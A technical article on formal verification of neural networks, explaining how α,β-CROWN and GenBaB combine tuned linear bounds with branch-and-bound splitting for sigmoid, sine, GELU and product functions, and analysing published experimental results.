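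The result is different if the verifier refreshes only the interval of z1, as Wang and colleagues' method would. For x ≥ 0, the bound is still 0.959, because the tangent at −1.068 is also valid on the old interval [−2, 2]. For x ≤ 0, z2 is in [0, 2] and could use the chord, but its old interval only allows tangents up to d_L. The relaxed sum is lowest at x = −0.917, where it equals 0.945. Since this x already satisfies x ≤ 0, no split multiplier can raise this minimum. The verified bound for the whole problem is the lower of the two, so it stays at 0.945 even though the split doubles the verifier's work.

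Splitting z2 at 0 within the subproblem x ≤ 0 fixes this. The part with z2 ≥ 0 gives 0.959. The part with z2 ≤ 0 contains only x = 0, and tangents at 0 prove the exact value, 1. The verifier ends up with three subproblems, though two would have been enough.

Split multipliers make a difference here when the lines are static. In the subproblem x ≥ 0, take the chord for z1 and keep DeepPoly's old line for z2. Their sum is

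0.8292 + 0.0854·x.

The minimum over the whole box is 0.658, at x = −2, which is exactly the bound before the split. Akinwande and colleagues note that a naive neuron split may fail to tighten the bound for this kind of reason. With β = 0.0854, x cancels and the bound rises to 0.829. In this case the verifier could also have shrunk the box to [0, 2], because the neuron's input is x itself, but it can't do that when the input combines many pixels.

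The table shows the results of further splits, with all intervals refreshed and all conditions enforced. The second split is at −1 and 1, and the third halves each part again. After the first split, the static lines are the chord where the curve is concave and the tangent at the left end where it is convex. Each figure is the lowest bound among the subproblems.

| Subproblems | Static lines | Best lines |
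|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.658 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 0.829 | 0.959 |
| 4 | 0.955 | 0.988 |
| 8 | 0.988 | 0.997 |

Without any split, tuning reduces the error from 0.342 to 0.055. With static lines, it takes four subproblems to get below 0.055. But tuning alone cannot prove that h is above 0.95, and a single split is enough to finish the proof. Each later round of splitting reduces the error by a factor of three to four in both columns, and tuning saves about one round.

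### Counting the cost

A simple estimate of the work is

subproblems × gradient steps × one propagation pass.

The first factor includes every subproblem the verifier bounds, even those it later splits. A proof that ends with n subproblems has bounded 2n − 1 in total. Static lines need one pass per subproblem, while tuned lines need one pass per gradient step, and each step also has to compute derivatives.

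Splitting with static lines proves h > 0.95 in the example after seven passes, ending with four subproblems. Tuning the lines, with 20 steps for each problem, takes 60 passes and ends with two subproblems. Splitting with static lines takes fewer passes here because a single input drives both neurons, so one cut tightens the bounds throughout the network.

The comparison reverses when there are many inputs. Consider the sum of 20 independent copies of the example, each with its own x in [−2, 2]. The true value is 20, and DeepPoly's lines give a lower bound of 13.2. Tuning adjusts all 40 neurons at once and raises the bound to 18.9, still with one problem and 20 steps, though each pass is larger. Splitting each input once at 0 and using static lines gives a bound of only 16.6 and produces 2^20 subproblems, more than a million. Each split doubles the number of subproblems but reduces error only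 at the two neurons that depend on the split input, leaving the other 38 unchanged.

Proving that the sum is above 19 requires both tuning the lines and splitting the intervals, because tuning can tighten the bound only up to a limit. With the best lines, splitting seven of the inputs at 0 is enough and produces 128 subproblems. Cutting one input into four parts and another into eight, at the points used for the table, also proves the property but needs only 32 subproblems.

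On real networks the counts are much larger. For the CIFAR-10 network with the most branches, Wang and colleagues' best version averaged 208,000 branches per property. With 20 steps each, that is about four million passes. These took only 118 seconds on average because a GPU bounds many subproblems at once. It handled about 1,760 branches per second, compared with 32 on a single CPU core. Multiplying branches by steps is therefore a better measure of arithmetic than of running time. Even as a measure of arithmetic, it works only if most intervals stay fixed, since recomputing them would make each pass require far more computation.

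Repeated splitting drives the relaxation error towards zero, so with enough time and suitable splits it can prove any property whose true minimum is positive. If the true minimum is exactly zero, the bound may keep approaching zero from below without reaching it, and the search may never finish.

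## How GPU verifiers alternate optimizing and splitting

α,β-CROWN tunes the lines for the whole problem first. If the tuned bound fails, it splits an interval, tunes the lines again in each part, and repeats. Wang and colleagues developed this procedure for ReLU networks. Shi and colleagues extended the splitting to sigmoid, tanh and many other functions in a framework called GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN.

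### One problem from start to finish

The two neurons from the previous section make a convenient test problem. Let x range over [−2, 2], let z1 = x and z2 = −x, and let the property be

h(x) = σ(z1) + σ(z2) − 0.95 > 0.

The property is true, since h is 0.05 for every x.

By default, the tool first looks for a counterexample. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the documentation of a MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN, lists a gradient-based search with 100 steps and 64 random restarts. In this case, the search finds no counterexample.

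The verifier then tunes the lines to compute the root bound. Even the best lines give a bound of only −0.005, so it moves on to branch and bound.

GenBaB keeps a pool of open subproblems in CPU memory. Each entry is a full set of pre-activation intervals, and the first entry is the set from the root. In each round, the verifier loads as many entries as fit on the GPU and splits one neuron in each.

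The test problem starts with a single entry, [−2, 2] for both neurons. Suppose the verifier splits z1 at 0. Both subproblems keep [−2, 2] for z2, and each gets a split multiplier. The GPU tunes the lines and multipliers of both subproblems at the same time. As in the previous section, only the subproblem with z1 ≥ 0 improves. It reaches 0.009, so the verifier discards it. The subproblem with z1 ≤ 0 stays at −0.005 and returns to the pool.

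In the second round, the verifier splits z2 at 0 in the remaining subproblem, which empties the pool and completes the proof. It has bounded five problems in total, the root and four subproblems.

On a real network, one round can cover thousands of subproblems. Wang and colleagues used batches of up to 4,096 on small convolutional networks, but only 8 on a residual network. Their algorithm also uses each bound to look for counterexamples. It runs the network on the input that minimizes the final linear function. If the output there is negative, the property is false and the search ends. The search also ends if the pool exceeds a set limit.

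### How many gradient steps each problem gets

MathWorks lists a default of 100 gradient steps for the root and 50 for each subproblem, and users can change both numbers. For a power-grid benchmark, zhouxingshi's *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml*, a settings file from the account of GenBaB's first author, allows 200 steps at the root. The table also lists Wang and colleagues' settings for ReLU networks.

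| Settings | Root steps | Steps per subproblem | Learning rate for lines, root | Learning rate for lines, subproblems | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8 to 4,096 |
| MathWorks defaults | 100 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 64 |
| Power-grid benchmark | 200 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 64 |

These are upper limits, because by default tuning stops after ten steps without an improvement. The tool also starts saving the best bound only after half of the steps, which is faster but can lose a good early bound.

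A proof that ends with n subproblems has bounded 2n − 2 problems besides the root, so the default limits add up to

100 + 50·(2n − 2) = 100n

gradient steps. That is 300 for the test problem. In a search that ends with 1,000 subproblems, the root accounts for at most 0.1% of the steps, although its steps take more computation if they also tune the lines behind the intervals. The number of steps per subproblem therefore largely determines how the verifier divides its time between optimizing and splitting. With 25 steps instead of 50, it could bound almost twice as many subproblems in the same time, but more of them might fail and need another split. Shi and colleagues do not compare different step counts, so their results do not show where the best balance lies for curved activations.

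The starting point matters as much as the number of steps. A subproblem can inherit its parent's lines, which remain valid on the shorter interval. If it also inherits the old multipliers and sets the new one to 0, its first bound equals its parent's, and tuning improves it from there. A subproblem that starts from static lines may need most of its steps to recover its parent's bound.

It is unclear from the published algorithms whether subproblems inherit these parameters. Wang and colleagues' pool stores each subproblem with its lower and upper bounds, and GenBaB's pool stores the intervals. Neither description lists line parameters or multipliers among the stored values.

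The default learning rates suggest that subproblems inherit lines that have already been optimized. The optimizer, Adam, usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in one step, and the rate shrinks by 2% per step. A tangent point can move by about 4.3 over 100 steps at the root, but only by about 0.3 over 50 steps in a subproblem, which is enough to adjust a good line but often too little to find one from scratch. The power-grid settings weaken this argument, though, because they use a higher rate in the subproblems than at the root.

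### Why most intervals stay frozen

The test problem needed a second round only because GenBaB freezes every interval except the split neuron's, so z2 kept its old one.

Freezing the intervals saves most of the computation. In the earlier example of a network with six hidden layers of 500 neurons, bounding one output takes six substitutions, while recomputing the intervals takes 15,000. Freezing them also saves memory. Shi and colleagues note that the memory needed for a subproblem then grows with network size no faster than the memory needed for an ordinary run of the network.

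Frozen intervals also make it easier to choose which neuron to split, because a split then changes only the lines of the functions that take the neuron's value as input. To estimate a split's effect, the verifier can reuse the linear bounds it has already stored for everything between those functions and the output.

The disadvantage is that after a split in an early layer, the lines of later neurons still have to cover the old intervals. The verifier can compensate by splitting the later neurons too, so frozen intervals slow the search but don't prevent it from finishing. They probably slow it more for sigmoid than for ReLU, where one split per neuron is enough.

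Every subproblem inherits the root's intervals, so spending extra time tightening them before the first split can help throughout the search. On small fully connected ReLU networks, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget tightening some of the intervals with an exact mixed-integer solver before starting branch and bound. That solver relies on ReLU having two linear pieces, so it cannot represent a sigmoid exactly.

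Newer versions of α,β-CROWN no longer keep the intervals completely fixed. The tool's entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describes a new method, Clip-and-Verify, that tightens the intervals and cuts away regions that cannot contain a counterexample. The developers report that it can reduce both the problem size and the running time by more than half when they verify neural Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system is stable.

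Narrower intervals do not always give better bounds, however. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try out possible splits of ReLU neurons before choosing one, and sometimes find tighter intervals as they do. They use these intervals in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN. They explain that CROWN's rule for ReLU lines adapts to the interval, so a tighter interval can produce a looser bound. Static sigmoid lines have the same problem, as the split at 1.9 in the previous section showed.

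### Choosing the neuron and the split point

For each candidate neuron, GenBaB estimates the bound each part would have after a split. To do this, it propagates the bound back to the neuron, replaces the neuron's value with a linear function of the network input stored at the root, and takes the minimum over the input box. It looks up the split point in a table that it computes once per network. For each interval on a grid, the table holds the point that leaves the smallest total area between the bounding lines.

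This area is based on static lines, not the lines that gradient ascent finds later. The test problem shows how much this can matter. With the smallest-area lines on each part, splitting [−2, 2] near 1.2 or −1.2 leaves an area of 0.151, compared with 0.163 for a split at 0, so a table based on area would give one of those points as the split.

Splitting z1 at 1.2 and tuning the lines gives a bound of 0.043 for the part with z1 ≥ 1.2. But the bound for the other part stays at −0.005, the same as at the root, even if the verifier recomputes both intervals. Its relaxed minimum lies near x = −0.917, where the split does not tighten either neuron's lower envelope. A split at 0 with both intervals recomputed would have proved the property at once, so the split with the smallest area is the worse one for this property.

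The table takes almost no time to use. Shi and colleagues computed it in 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and 55 seconds for a tanh network, then reused it for every image. It covers intervals within [−5, 5] in steps of 0.01. For other intervals, the verifier looks up the nearest entry, and if that entry's split point lies outside the actual interval, the verifier splits the interval in the middle. The framework also allows more than two parts per split, an option already present in Shi, Jin and colleagues (2023), *Formal Verification for Neural Networks with General Nonlinearities via Branch-and-Bound*, but the default in α,β-CROWN is two.

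### Sine, GELU and products

The steps above also work for functions that are not S-shaped. For each new function, the verifier needs a family of valid lines to tune and a table of split points. Shi and colleagues derived such families of lines for sine, GELU and products.

The sine function can have several peaks and troughs within one interval. If the chord is a valid lower or upper line, GenBaB uses it without tuning it. If the function only rises or only falls over the interval and has at most one inflection point, GenBaB applies the tangent rules for S-shaped activations.

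In the remaining cases, the lower line touches the curve near a trough. The first trough after l and the last one before u are at

3π/2 + 2π·⌊(l + π/2)/(2π)⌋ and 3π/2 + 2π·⌊(u − 3π/2)/(2π)⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Near the first trough, the tangent point can lie anywhere from a to the trough itself, where a is the point whose tangent passes through the left end of the curve:

sin(l) = sin(a) + cos(a)·(l − a).

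Near the last trough, it can lie anywhere from the trough to b, the point whose tangent passes through the right end:

sin(u) = sin(b) + cos(b)·(u − b).

The tangent at either trough is the flat line at −1, so the two ranges join there and a single parameter covers both. As the parameter increases, the line's slope goes from negative to zero to positive. On [0, 3π], for example, the only trough is at 4.712, and the tangent point can lie between 4.493 and 4.931, which gives slopes from −0.217 to 0.217. The upper line works the same way, with peaks instead of troughs.

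GELU is convex between −√2 and √2 and concave outside that range. An interval on one side of 0 contains at most one inflection point, so the S-shaped rules apply again. If the interval straddles 0, the upper line is the chord and only the lower line is adjustable. With G for GELU, the limits a and b on its tangent point solve

G(l) = G(a) + G'(a)·(l − a) and G(u) = G(b) + G'(b)·(u − b),

and every tangent point between them is valid. On [−3, 3] the limits are about −0.976 and 0.976. As with sigmoid, the verifier finds them by binary search.

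Products appear in LSTMs, which multiply one signal by another to control what the network remembers, and in transformers. A product xy has two inputs, so the bounds are planes instead of lines. Let x lie in [x_L, x_U] and y in [y_L, y_U]. Then (x − x_L)(y − y_L) cannot be negative, and neither can (x_U − x)(y_U − y). Multiplying these out gives two lower planes:

P1 = y_L·x + x_L·y − x_L·y_L,

P2 = y_U·x + x_U·y − x_U·y_U.

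The products (x − x_L)(y_U − y) and (x_U − x)(y − y_L) cannot be negative either, and they give two upper planes:

Q1 = y_U·x + x_L·y − x_L·y_U,

Q2 = y_L·x + x_U·y − x_U·y_L.

Any weighted average of two valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so the verifier can tune a weight λ between 0 and 1 and use

λ·P1 + (1 − λ)·P2.

A second weight does the same for the upper planes. The smallest-volume rule gives no way to choose a plane here, because P1, P2 and every average of the two leave the same volume between themselves and the product. The choice must therefore depend on the effect on the output, which makes products a natural case for gradient ascent.

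Splitting also works differently for products. The higher of P1 and P2 is the convex envelope of xy, and the largest gap between this envelope and xy is a quarter of the product of the two interval widths. Halving the interval of x therefore only halves the gap, whereas halving a short interval of a sigmoid divides its error limit by four.

In these networks, one value often feeds several functions. An LSTM's cell state, for example, goes into both a product and a tanh. GenBaB therefore splits the value's interval, which tightens the bounds on every function that uses it, and chooses the split point that minimizes the sum of their areas or volumes. Functions of two inputs need much larger tables, because each entry depends on four end points instead of two. Even with a coarser step of 0.1, the table for products takes 800 MB, compared with 4 MB for a function of one input. Computing the tables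 for an LSTM took almost 13 minutes.

### Solvers, counterexamples and input boxes

Other verifiers split sigmoid neurons without this gradient ascent. VeriNet (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) runs branch and bound on sigmoid and tanh networks with a commercial linear-programming solver. The solver can treat a split condition as one more constraint, so it needs no separate procedure for tuning multipliers. But such solvers are hard to run in parallel on a GPU, which limits how many subproblems they can handle. Shi and colleagues could not test VeriNet on their larger networks because the solver required a licence they could not get.

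In 2022, Wu and colleagues added counterexample-guided refinement for sigmoid to Marabou. Davis and colleagues describe Marabou as a CPU-based verifier built on SMT solving, which combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. In counterexample-guided refinement, the solver looks for values that satisfy the relaxed problem but violate the property. If the real network reproduces these values, they are a true counterexample. Otherwise, the solver tightens the relaxation where it differs from the network and tries again.

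In the test problem, the relaxed solution could be x = 0 with both activations at 0.473. The actual network gives 0.5 for each, so this is not a real counterexample, and the solver refines the relaxation at 0. This refinement takes the property into account, whereas GenBaB's table of split points depends only on the interval. However, the solver has to find a complete relaxed solution before each refinement.

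When a network has only a few inputs, a verifier can split the input box instead of the neurons' intervals. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for control problems, where the input may be a state with just two coordinates. Each half of a split box is still a box, so the split needs no multipliers. The verifier recomputes the intervals for each smaller box, which can tighten them for all the neurons at once.

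Input splitting suits the test problem well. With static lines, four boxes and seven propagation passes are enough for a proof, as shown in the previous section. Under its default settings, α,β-CROWN splits neurons instead and can take up to 300 gradient steps. Li and colleagues describe the general strategy as processing tens of thousands of small boxes at once, for which coarse bounds are often good enough. The developers' settings for the aircraft collision networks, which have five inputs, follow the same approach. In the version reproduced by MathWorks, the tool uses plain CROWN instead of tuned lines and processes 1,000 subproblems per batch. It can also switch to tuned lines if a problem is still unproved after a set time.

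The method becomes impractical when there are many inputs. Halving the range of every pixel of an MNIST image just once would produce 2^784 boxes.

When a controller acts over many time steps, splitting only the initial states may leave later states poorly bounded. CLIPPER, by Akinwande and colleagues, treats the controller and the system it controls as one large graph. It can split the initial box, the range of a state at any later step, or the interval of a neuron in the controller. Splitting a state tightens the bounds on every part of the system's dynamics that depends on it. Those bounds have free slopes, and CLIPPER computes the intercept for each slope from a grid of points that already encloses the function, much as SLiR shifts a line against a piecewise linear envelope.

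Splitting smooth neurons is still uncommon in competition tools. Of the six highest-placed tools in 2025, only α,β-CROWN has an entry in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that mentions splitting general nonlinear functions. PyRAT, which came third, supports sigmoid but splits either the inputs or ReLU neurons. CORA, which came fourth, splits inputs and neurons together, but its entry does not list the activations this covers.

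## Experiments with splitting switched on and off

The GenBaB experiments show how much splitting adds once a verifier has tuned its bounding lines. Shi and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with CROWN's static lines, with tuned lines, and with tuned lines plus splitting. The second setting also tunes the lines used to compute the pre-activation intervals. Each experiment ran on a single GPU, and splitting was limited to 300 seconds per image.

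### Eight MNIST networks

The first test used eight sigmoid and tanh networks and the first 100 MNIST test images. In the table, 6 × 100 means six layers of 100 neurons, and ConvSmall is a small convolutional network. The last column gives the upper limit, the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample.

| Network | Static lines | Tuned lines | Tuned lines and splits | Not refuted |
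|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6 × 100 | 53 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid 6 × 200 | 63 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid 9 × 100 | 49 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid ConvSmall | 65 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Tanh 6 × 100 | 18 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh 6 × 200 | 24 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Tanh 9 × 100 | 44 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| Tanh ConvSmall | 55 | 69 | 75 | 98 |
| Total | 371 | 553 | 585 | 766 |

Tuning adds 182 proofs and splitting adds another 32, but the gains vary by network. On the 6 × 100 tanh network, tuning raises the number of proofs from 18 to 65 and splitting adds none. On the convolutional sigmoid network, splitting proves eight more images and leaves only five undecided.

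Shi and colleagues single out sigmoid 9 × 100 and tanh 6 × 100 as hard to improve by splitting. They suggest that the root bounds of the remaining images are too loose, possibly because these networks were not trained for robustness. That would fit how the search works, because a few splits cannot raise a bound from far below zero to above zero.

Part of the gain from tuning reflects a weak starting point, since DeepPoly's static lines do better than CROWN's on two of the tanh networks. Using the better static rule for each network gives 406 proofs instead of 371. Against that baseline, tuning adds 147 proofs.

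The order of the settings also affects the comparison. Splitting is added last, so the table counts only the images it verifies that tuned lines alone cannot. Splitting with static lines might have verified many of the 182 images that tuning added, just as four subproblems with static lines gave a better bound than tuning in the earlier example with two neurons. The table therefore doesn't show which of the two does more by itself.

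### Harder images from CIFAR-10

Splitting appears to do much better in the second test, which used twelve networks for CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues trained these networks on adversarial examples, and each pixel could change by up to 1/255. They removed every image that CROWN could verify with its static lines and every image for which an attack found a counterexample, then kept the first 100 remaining images for each network.

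The table shows tuned lines without splits, followed by three versions of splitting. The basic version uses a rule from ReLU verification to choose which neuron to split, and always splits the interval in the middle. The next version chooses the neuron with GenBaB's own rule, and the full version also takes the split point from GenBaB's table of split points.

| Network | No splits | Basic splitting | Better choice of neuron | Full GenBaB |
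|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4 × 500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid 6 × 100 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid 6 × 200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Tanh 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh 6 × 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Sine 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine 4 × 200 | 2 | 8 | 34 | 35 |
| Sine 4 × 500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GELU 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU 4 × 200 | 33 | 54 | 59 | 65 |
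| GELU 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

On the six sigmoid and tanh networks, tuned lines verify 157 of the 600 images and full GenBaB verifies 255. Static lines verify none, but only because the filter removed every image they could verify.

The filter also makes the relative gain from splitting look larger. On the 4 × 100 sigmoid network, splitting roughly doubles the count, from 28 to 58. If the filter had removed 100 easy images to find these 100 hard ones, the counts without the filter would be 128 and 158 out of 200, an increase of less than a quarter. Shi and colleagues do not report how many images the filter removed, so readers cannot convert the counts into shares of the whole test set.

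Applying the same filter to the MNIST results makes the two tests easier to compare. Of the 766 images without a counterexample, static lines fail on 395. Tuning proves 182 of these (46%), and splitting proves another 32 (8%). On the six CIFAR-10 networks, tuning proves 26% and splitting another 16%. Splitting therefore adds more on CIFAR-10, even when the images are selected in the same way. Differences in training may be one reason, but the data and the perturbation sizes differ too.

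The gain from splitting shrinks as the networks get wider. Between the 4 × 100 and 4 × 500 networks, it falls from 30 images to 8 for sigmoid, from 56 to 18 for sine and from 38 to 12 for GELU. This is probably because one split directly tightens the lines of only one neuron, which is a smaller part of a wider network. The gain also seems to shrink with depth, as adding two layers of 100 neurons reduces it from 24 to 4 for tanh and from 30 to 21 for sigmoid.

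### A poor choice of neuron wastes most of the gain

On the sigmoid and tanh networks, full GenBaB adds 98 proofs to those found by optimizing the bounding lines alone, and the basic version adds 23. Of the 75 proofs between them, 71 come from the better rule for choosing which neuron to split and 4 from the table of split points. The table helps more for GELU, where it adds 17 proofs across three networks. Shi and colleagues did not test the table with the basic rule, so how much it helps when neurons are chosen poorly is unknown.

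The basic rule adapts BaBSR, a rule for ReLU networks. To estimate how much a split would improve the bound, it carries the bound back only as far as the node before the split neuron, then drops the remaining linear terms. GenBaB's rule keeps these terms.

Dropping the terms does little harm on ReLU networks. Shi and colleagues verified 45.6% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a small convolutional ReLU network with BaBSR, and 46.0% with GenBaB's rule. On the 4 × 100 sigmoid network, the same change of rule raises the number verified from 34 to 57. Researchers who applied a ReLU rule unchanged to sigmoid networks could therefore conclude that splitting hardly helps them.

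However, a better estimate can take too much computation to be worthwhile. In the 2023 version of their work, Shi and colleagues also computed actual bounds for a shortlist of neurons before choosing one to split. With GenBaB's rule, this reduced the total on the six sigmoid and tanh networks from 234 to 225. The extra computation leaves less time for the search, so the hardest images hit the time limit.

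The 2023 version also includes a test without split multipliers. This test divided each interval into three equal parts instead of two, so its counts differ from those in the table.

| Networks | No splits | Splits without multipliers | Splits with multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid and tanh (six) | 157 | 217 | 234 |
| Sine (three) | 10 | 92 | 126 |
| GELU (three) | 104 | 147 | 159 |

Without multipliers, splitting an interval helps only because the bounding lines can be closer to the activation function on the shorter intervals. Splitting without multipliers still gives 60 of the 77 extra proofs on the sigmoid and tanh networks.

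For sigmoid, splitting an interval into three parts instead of two makes almost no difference. Over the four sigmoid networks, the verifier finds 185 proofs with two parts and 184 with three. For sine, three parts are better, with 127 proofs against 108. Three parts also seem to make the choice of neuron less critical. On the sine networks, the basic rule verified 94 images with three parts, but only 24 with two parts in the later paper. Other changes to the code between the two versions may have contributed to this difference.

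### How training and perturbation size change the result

In the 2023 version, Shi and colleagues repeated the test on four sigmoid networks trained with SABR, a method that makes networks easier to verify. They applied the same filter, again with 100 images per network.

| Training of the four sigmoid networks | No splits | Basic rule | GenBaB's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | 126 | 136 | 184 |
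| With SABR | 235 | 285 | 302 |

After SABR training, tuned lines verify 235 of the 400 images, almost twice as many as after adversarial training. Splitting adds 67 proofs, slightly more than the 58 before. The choice of neuron matters less, since the basic rule finds 50 of the 67, possibly because many root bounds on these networks are only just below zero, so even poorly chosen splits can lift them above zero.

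Larger perturbations seem to have the opposite effect. Shi and colleagues tested 4 × 100 networks with changes of up to 2/255 and 8/255 per pixel. Each cell below gives the number of images verified without and with splitting. The column for 1/255 repeats the earlier results.

| Activation | 1/255 | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 → 58 | 33 → 56 | 16 → 37 |
| Tanh | 25 → 49 | 15 → 26 | 11 → 19 |
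| Sine | 4 → 60 | 11 → 65 | 2 → 22 |
| GELU | 44 → 82 | 39 → 65 | 34 → 35 |

Over the four activations, splitting adds 148 proofs at 1/255, 114 at 2/255 and 50 at 8/255. Wider input ranges give wider pre-activation intervals, so it takes more splits to bring the lines close to the curves. A proof for 2/255 also covers 1/255, yet the sigmoid count without splits rises from 28 at 1/255 to 33 at 2/255. The columns therefore probably don't cover the same images on the same networks, so the table supports a general downward trend but doesn't give a precise rate of decline.

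### Functions that bend more than once

Splitting raises the number of verified images on the 4 × 100 sine network from 4 to 60, the most striking gain in these experiments. When an interval covers several periods of sine, every valid line is nearly flat and close to −1 or 1, so tuning the lines makes little difference. Once splitting reduces the interval to part of a period, the lines can follow the curve. Tuning is therefore a much weaker substitute for splitting with functions like sine than with sigmoid or tanh.

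Splitting also helps with GELU, which bends less than sine. On a residual network with GELU, Shi and colleagues verified 24 images without splitting and 74 with it, for perturbations of up to 2/255. The network has six convolutional and fully connected layers in total, so a large gain is possible outside small fully connected networks.

Splitting helps less on LSTMs. On an MNIST model, it raised the number of verified images from 82 to 84, with an upper limit of 98. On two CIFAR-10 models, tested on 100 images each, it raised the number from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14. PROVER, an older verifier specialized for LSTMs, verified 63, 8 and 3 images on the three models, so here too most of the improvement over PROVER came without splitting.

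The 2023 version did better than the later one on all three LSTMs, with 86, 25 and 15. It used three equal parts per split, while the later version used two and took the split points from the table.

### Vision transformers gain mostly from splitting ReLUs

Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches and contain products, divisions, squares, square roots and exponentials. On one of these networks, α,β-CROWN verified one image without splitting and 49 with GenBaB. The improvement may not come from splitting these smooth functions, because the networks also contain ReLUs, which α,β-CROWN could split before GenBaB existed.

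Shi and colleagues ran this comparison separately. In the table, a name such as "1 layer, 3 heads" gives the size of the transformer. Heads are the parallel units that relate the patches to one another. The last row is for the power-grid benchmark, in which a network proposes an operating plan for power plants and the verifier checks it against physical constraints.

| Model | No splits | ReLU splits only | All splits | Not refuted |
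|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |
| Power grid | 16 | 18 or 21 | 22 | 22 |

Across the four transformers, tuned lines find 22 proofs, and splitting only ReLUs adds 213. Allowing splits of all the other functions as well adds only 7 more. Those other splits might still find many of the same proofs if the verifier could not split ReLUs, but Shi and colleagues did not test this.

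For the power-grid models, the result of splitting only ReLU neurons depends on how the verifier chooses them. The verifier proved 18 properties with α,β-CROWN's usual rule for ReLU and 21 with GenBaB's rule. When it also split the other functions, it proved all 22.

With splitting, the 2023 version verified only 15, 34, 28 and 24 images on the four transformers, or 101 in total, compared with 242 in the later paper. The counts without splitting and the upper limits are identical in both, which suggests that the networks and images stayed the same. If so, changes to the splitting procedure or its implementation must have more than doubled the total.

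Shi and colleagues also tested three smaller networks with one layer of self-attention, the operation in a transformer that relates image patches to one another. The table gives results on 500 MNIST images and includes a specialized method that Wei and colleagues published in 2023.

| Network | Wei and colleagues | Tuned lines | Tuned lines and splits | Not refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
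| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Big | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

On the biggest network, optimizing the bounding lines alone verifies 30 fewer images than the specialized method, but adding splitting verifies more images than that method. Wei and colleagues derived bounds for softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, as a whole. α,β-CROWN breaks softmax into simpler operations, so splitting probably compensates for a looser relaxation here. A verifier that combined their better softmax bounds with splitting might verify even more images.

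### Splitting without tuning the lines

GenBaB's experiments do not include splitting with static bounding lines. Shi and colleagues ran VeriNet, which comes closest to that setting, on the six fully connected MNIST networks.

| Network | CROWN, static lines | VeriNet, static lines and splits | α,β-CROWN, tuned lines | GenBaB, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6 × 100 | 53 | 65 | 62 | 71 |
| Sigmoid 6 × 200 | 63 | 81 | 81 | 83 |
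| Sigmoid 9 × 100 | 49 | 56 | 62 | 62 |
| Tanh 6 × 100 | 18 | 31 | 65 | 65 |
| Tanh 6 × 200 | 24 | 30 | 72 | 78 |
| Tanh 9 × 100 | 44 | 16 | 58 | 59 |

On sigmoid, the two approaches verify almost the same number of images, 202 for VeriNet and 205 for tuned lines. On tanh, VeriNet verifies 77, compared with 195 for tuned lines.

Splitting alone cannot explain the tanh result. Splitting gives a verifier more ways to prove a property, yet VeriNet verified fewer tanh images in total than CROWN did with static lines and no splits (77 versus 86). On the 9 × 100 network, it verified 16 to CROWN's 44. VeriNet uses different static lines, a different splitting rule and a linear-programming solver instead of bound propagation on a GPU. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

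VeriNet's running times also suggest that long searches contributed little. In the 2023 version, Shi and colleagues report that VeriNet took an average of 0.68 seconds for each sigmoid image it verified. All 202 proofs took about 137 seconds in total, so at most 13 of them could have taken ten seconds or longer. Most of the proofs must have needed few splits or none. The near tie on sigmoid is therefore weak evidence of how well a long search with static lines would do.

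Marabou's results on the sigmoid networks are even harder to use. The MNIST comparison lists 65, 75, 96 and 63 verified images for it, as reported by Wu and colleagues in 2022. The third count is for the 9 × 100 network, where an attack leaves only 92 images that could be provable. At least four of the 96 proofs must therefore be wrong, assuming that both figures refer to the same network, images and perturbation size. Shi and colleagues mark this count as not fully valid. The other three counts are below their limits, but that does not show they are correct.

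### The time spent on each proof

GenBaB's experiments gave splitting much more time than tuning. Tuning stopped after at most 100 gradient steps, and its proofs on the fully connected MNIST networks took 1.8 seconds on average for sigmoid and 2.9 for tanh. Splitting could continue for up to 300 seconds. The 2023 version by Shi and colleagues has enough detail to estimate how much time each extra proof took.

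| Networks | Setting | Verified, of 300 | Average time per verified image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Static lines | 165 | 0.91 s |
| Sigmoid | Tuned lines | 205 | 1.78 s |
| Sigmoid | Tuned lines and splits | 216 | 5.48 s |
| Tanh | Static lines | 86 | 1.34 s |
| Tanh | Tuned lines | 195 | 2.87 s |
| Tanh | Tuned lines and splits | 202 | 4.47 s |

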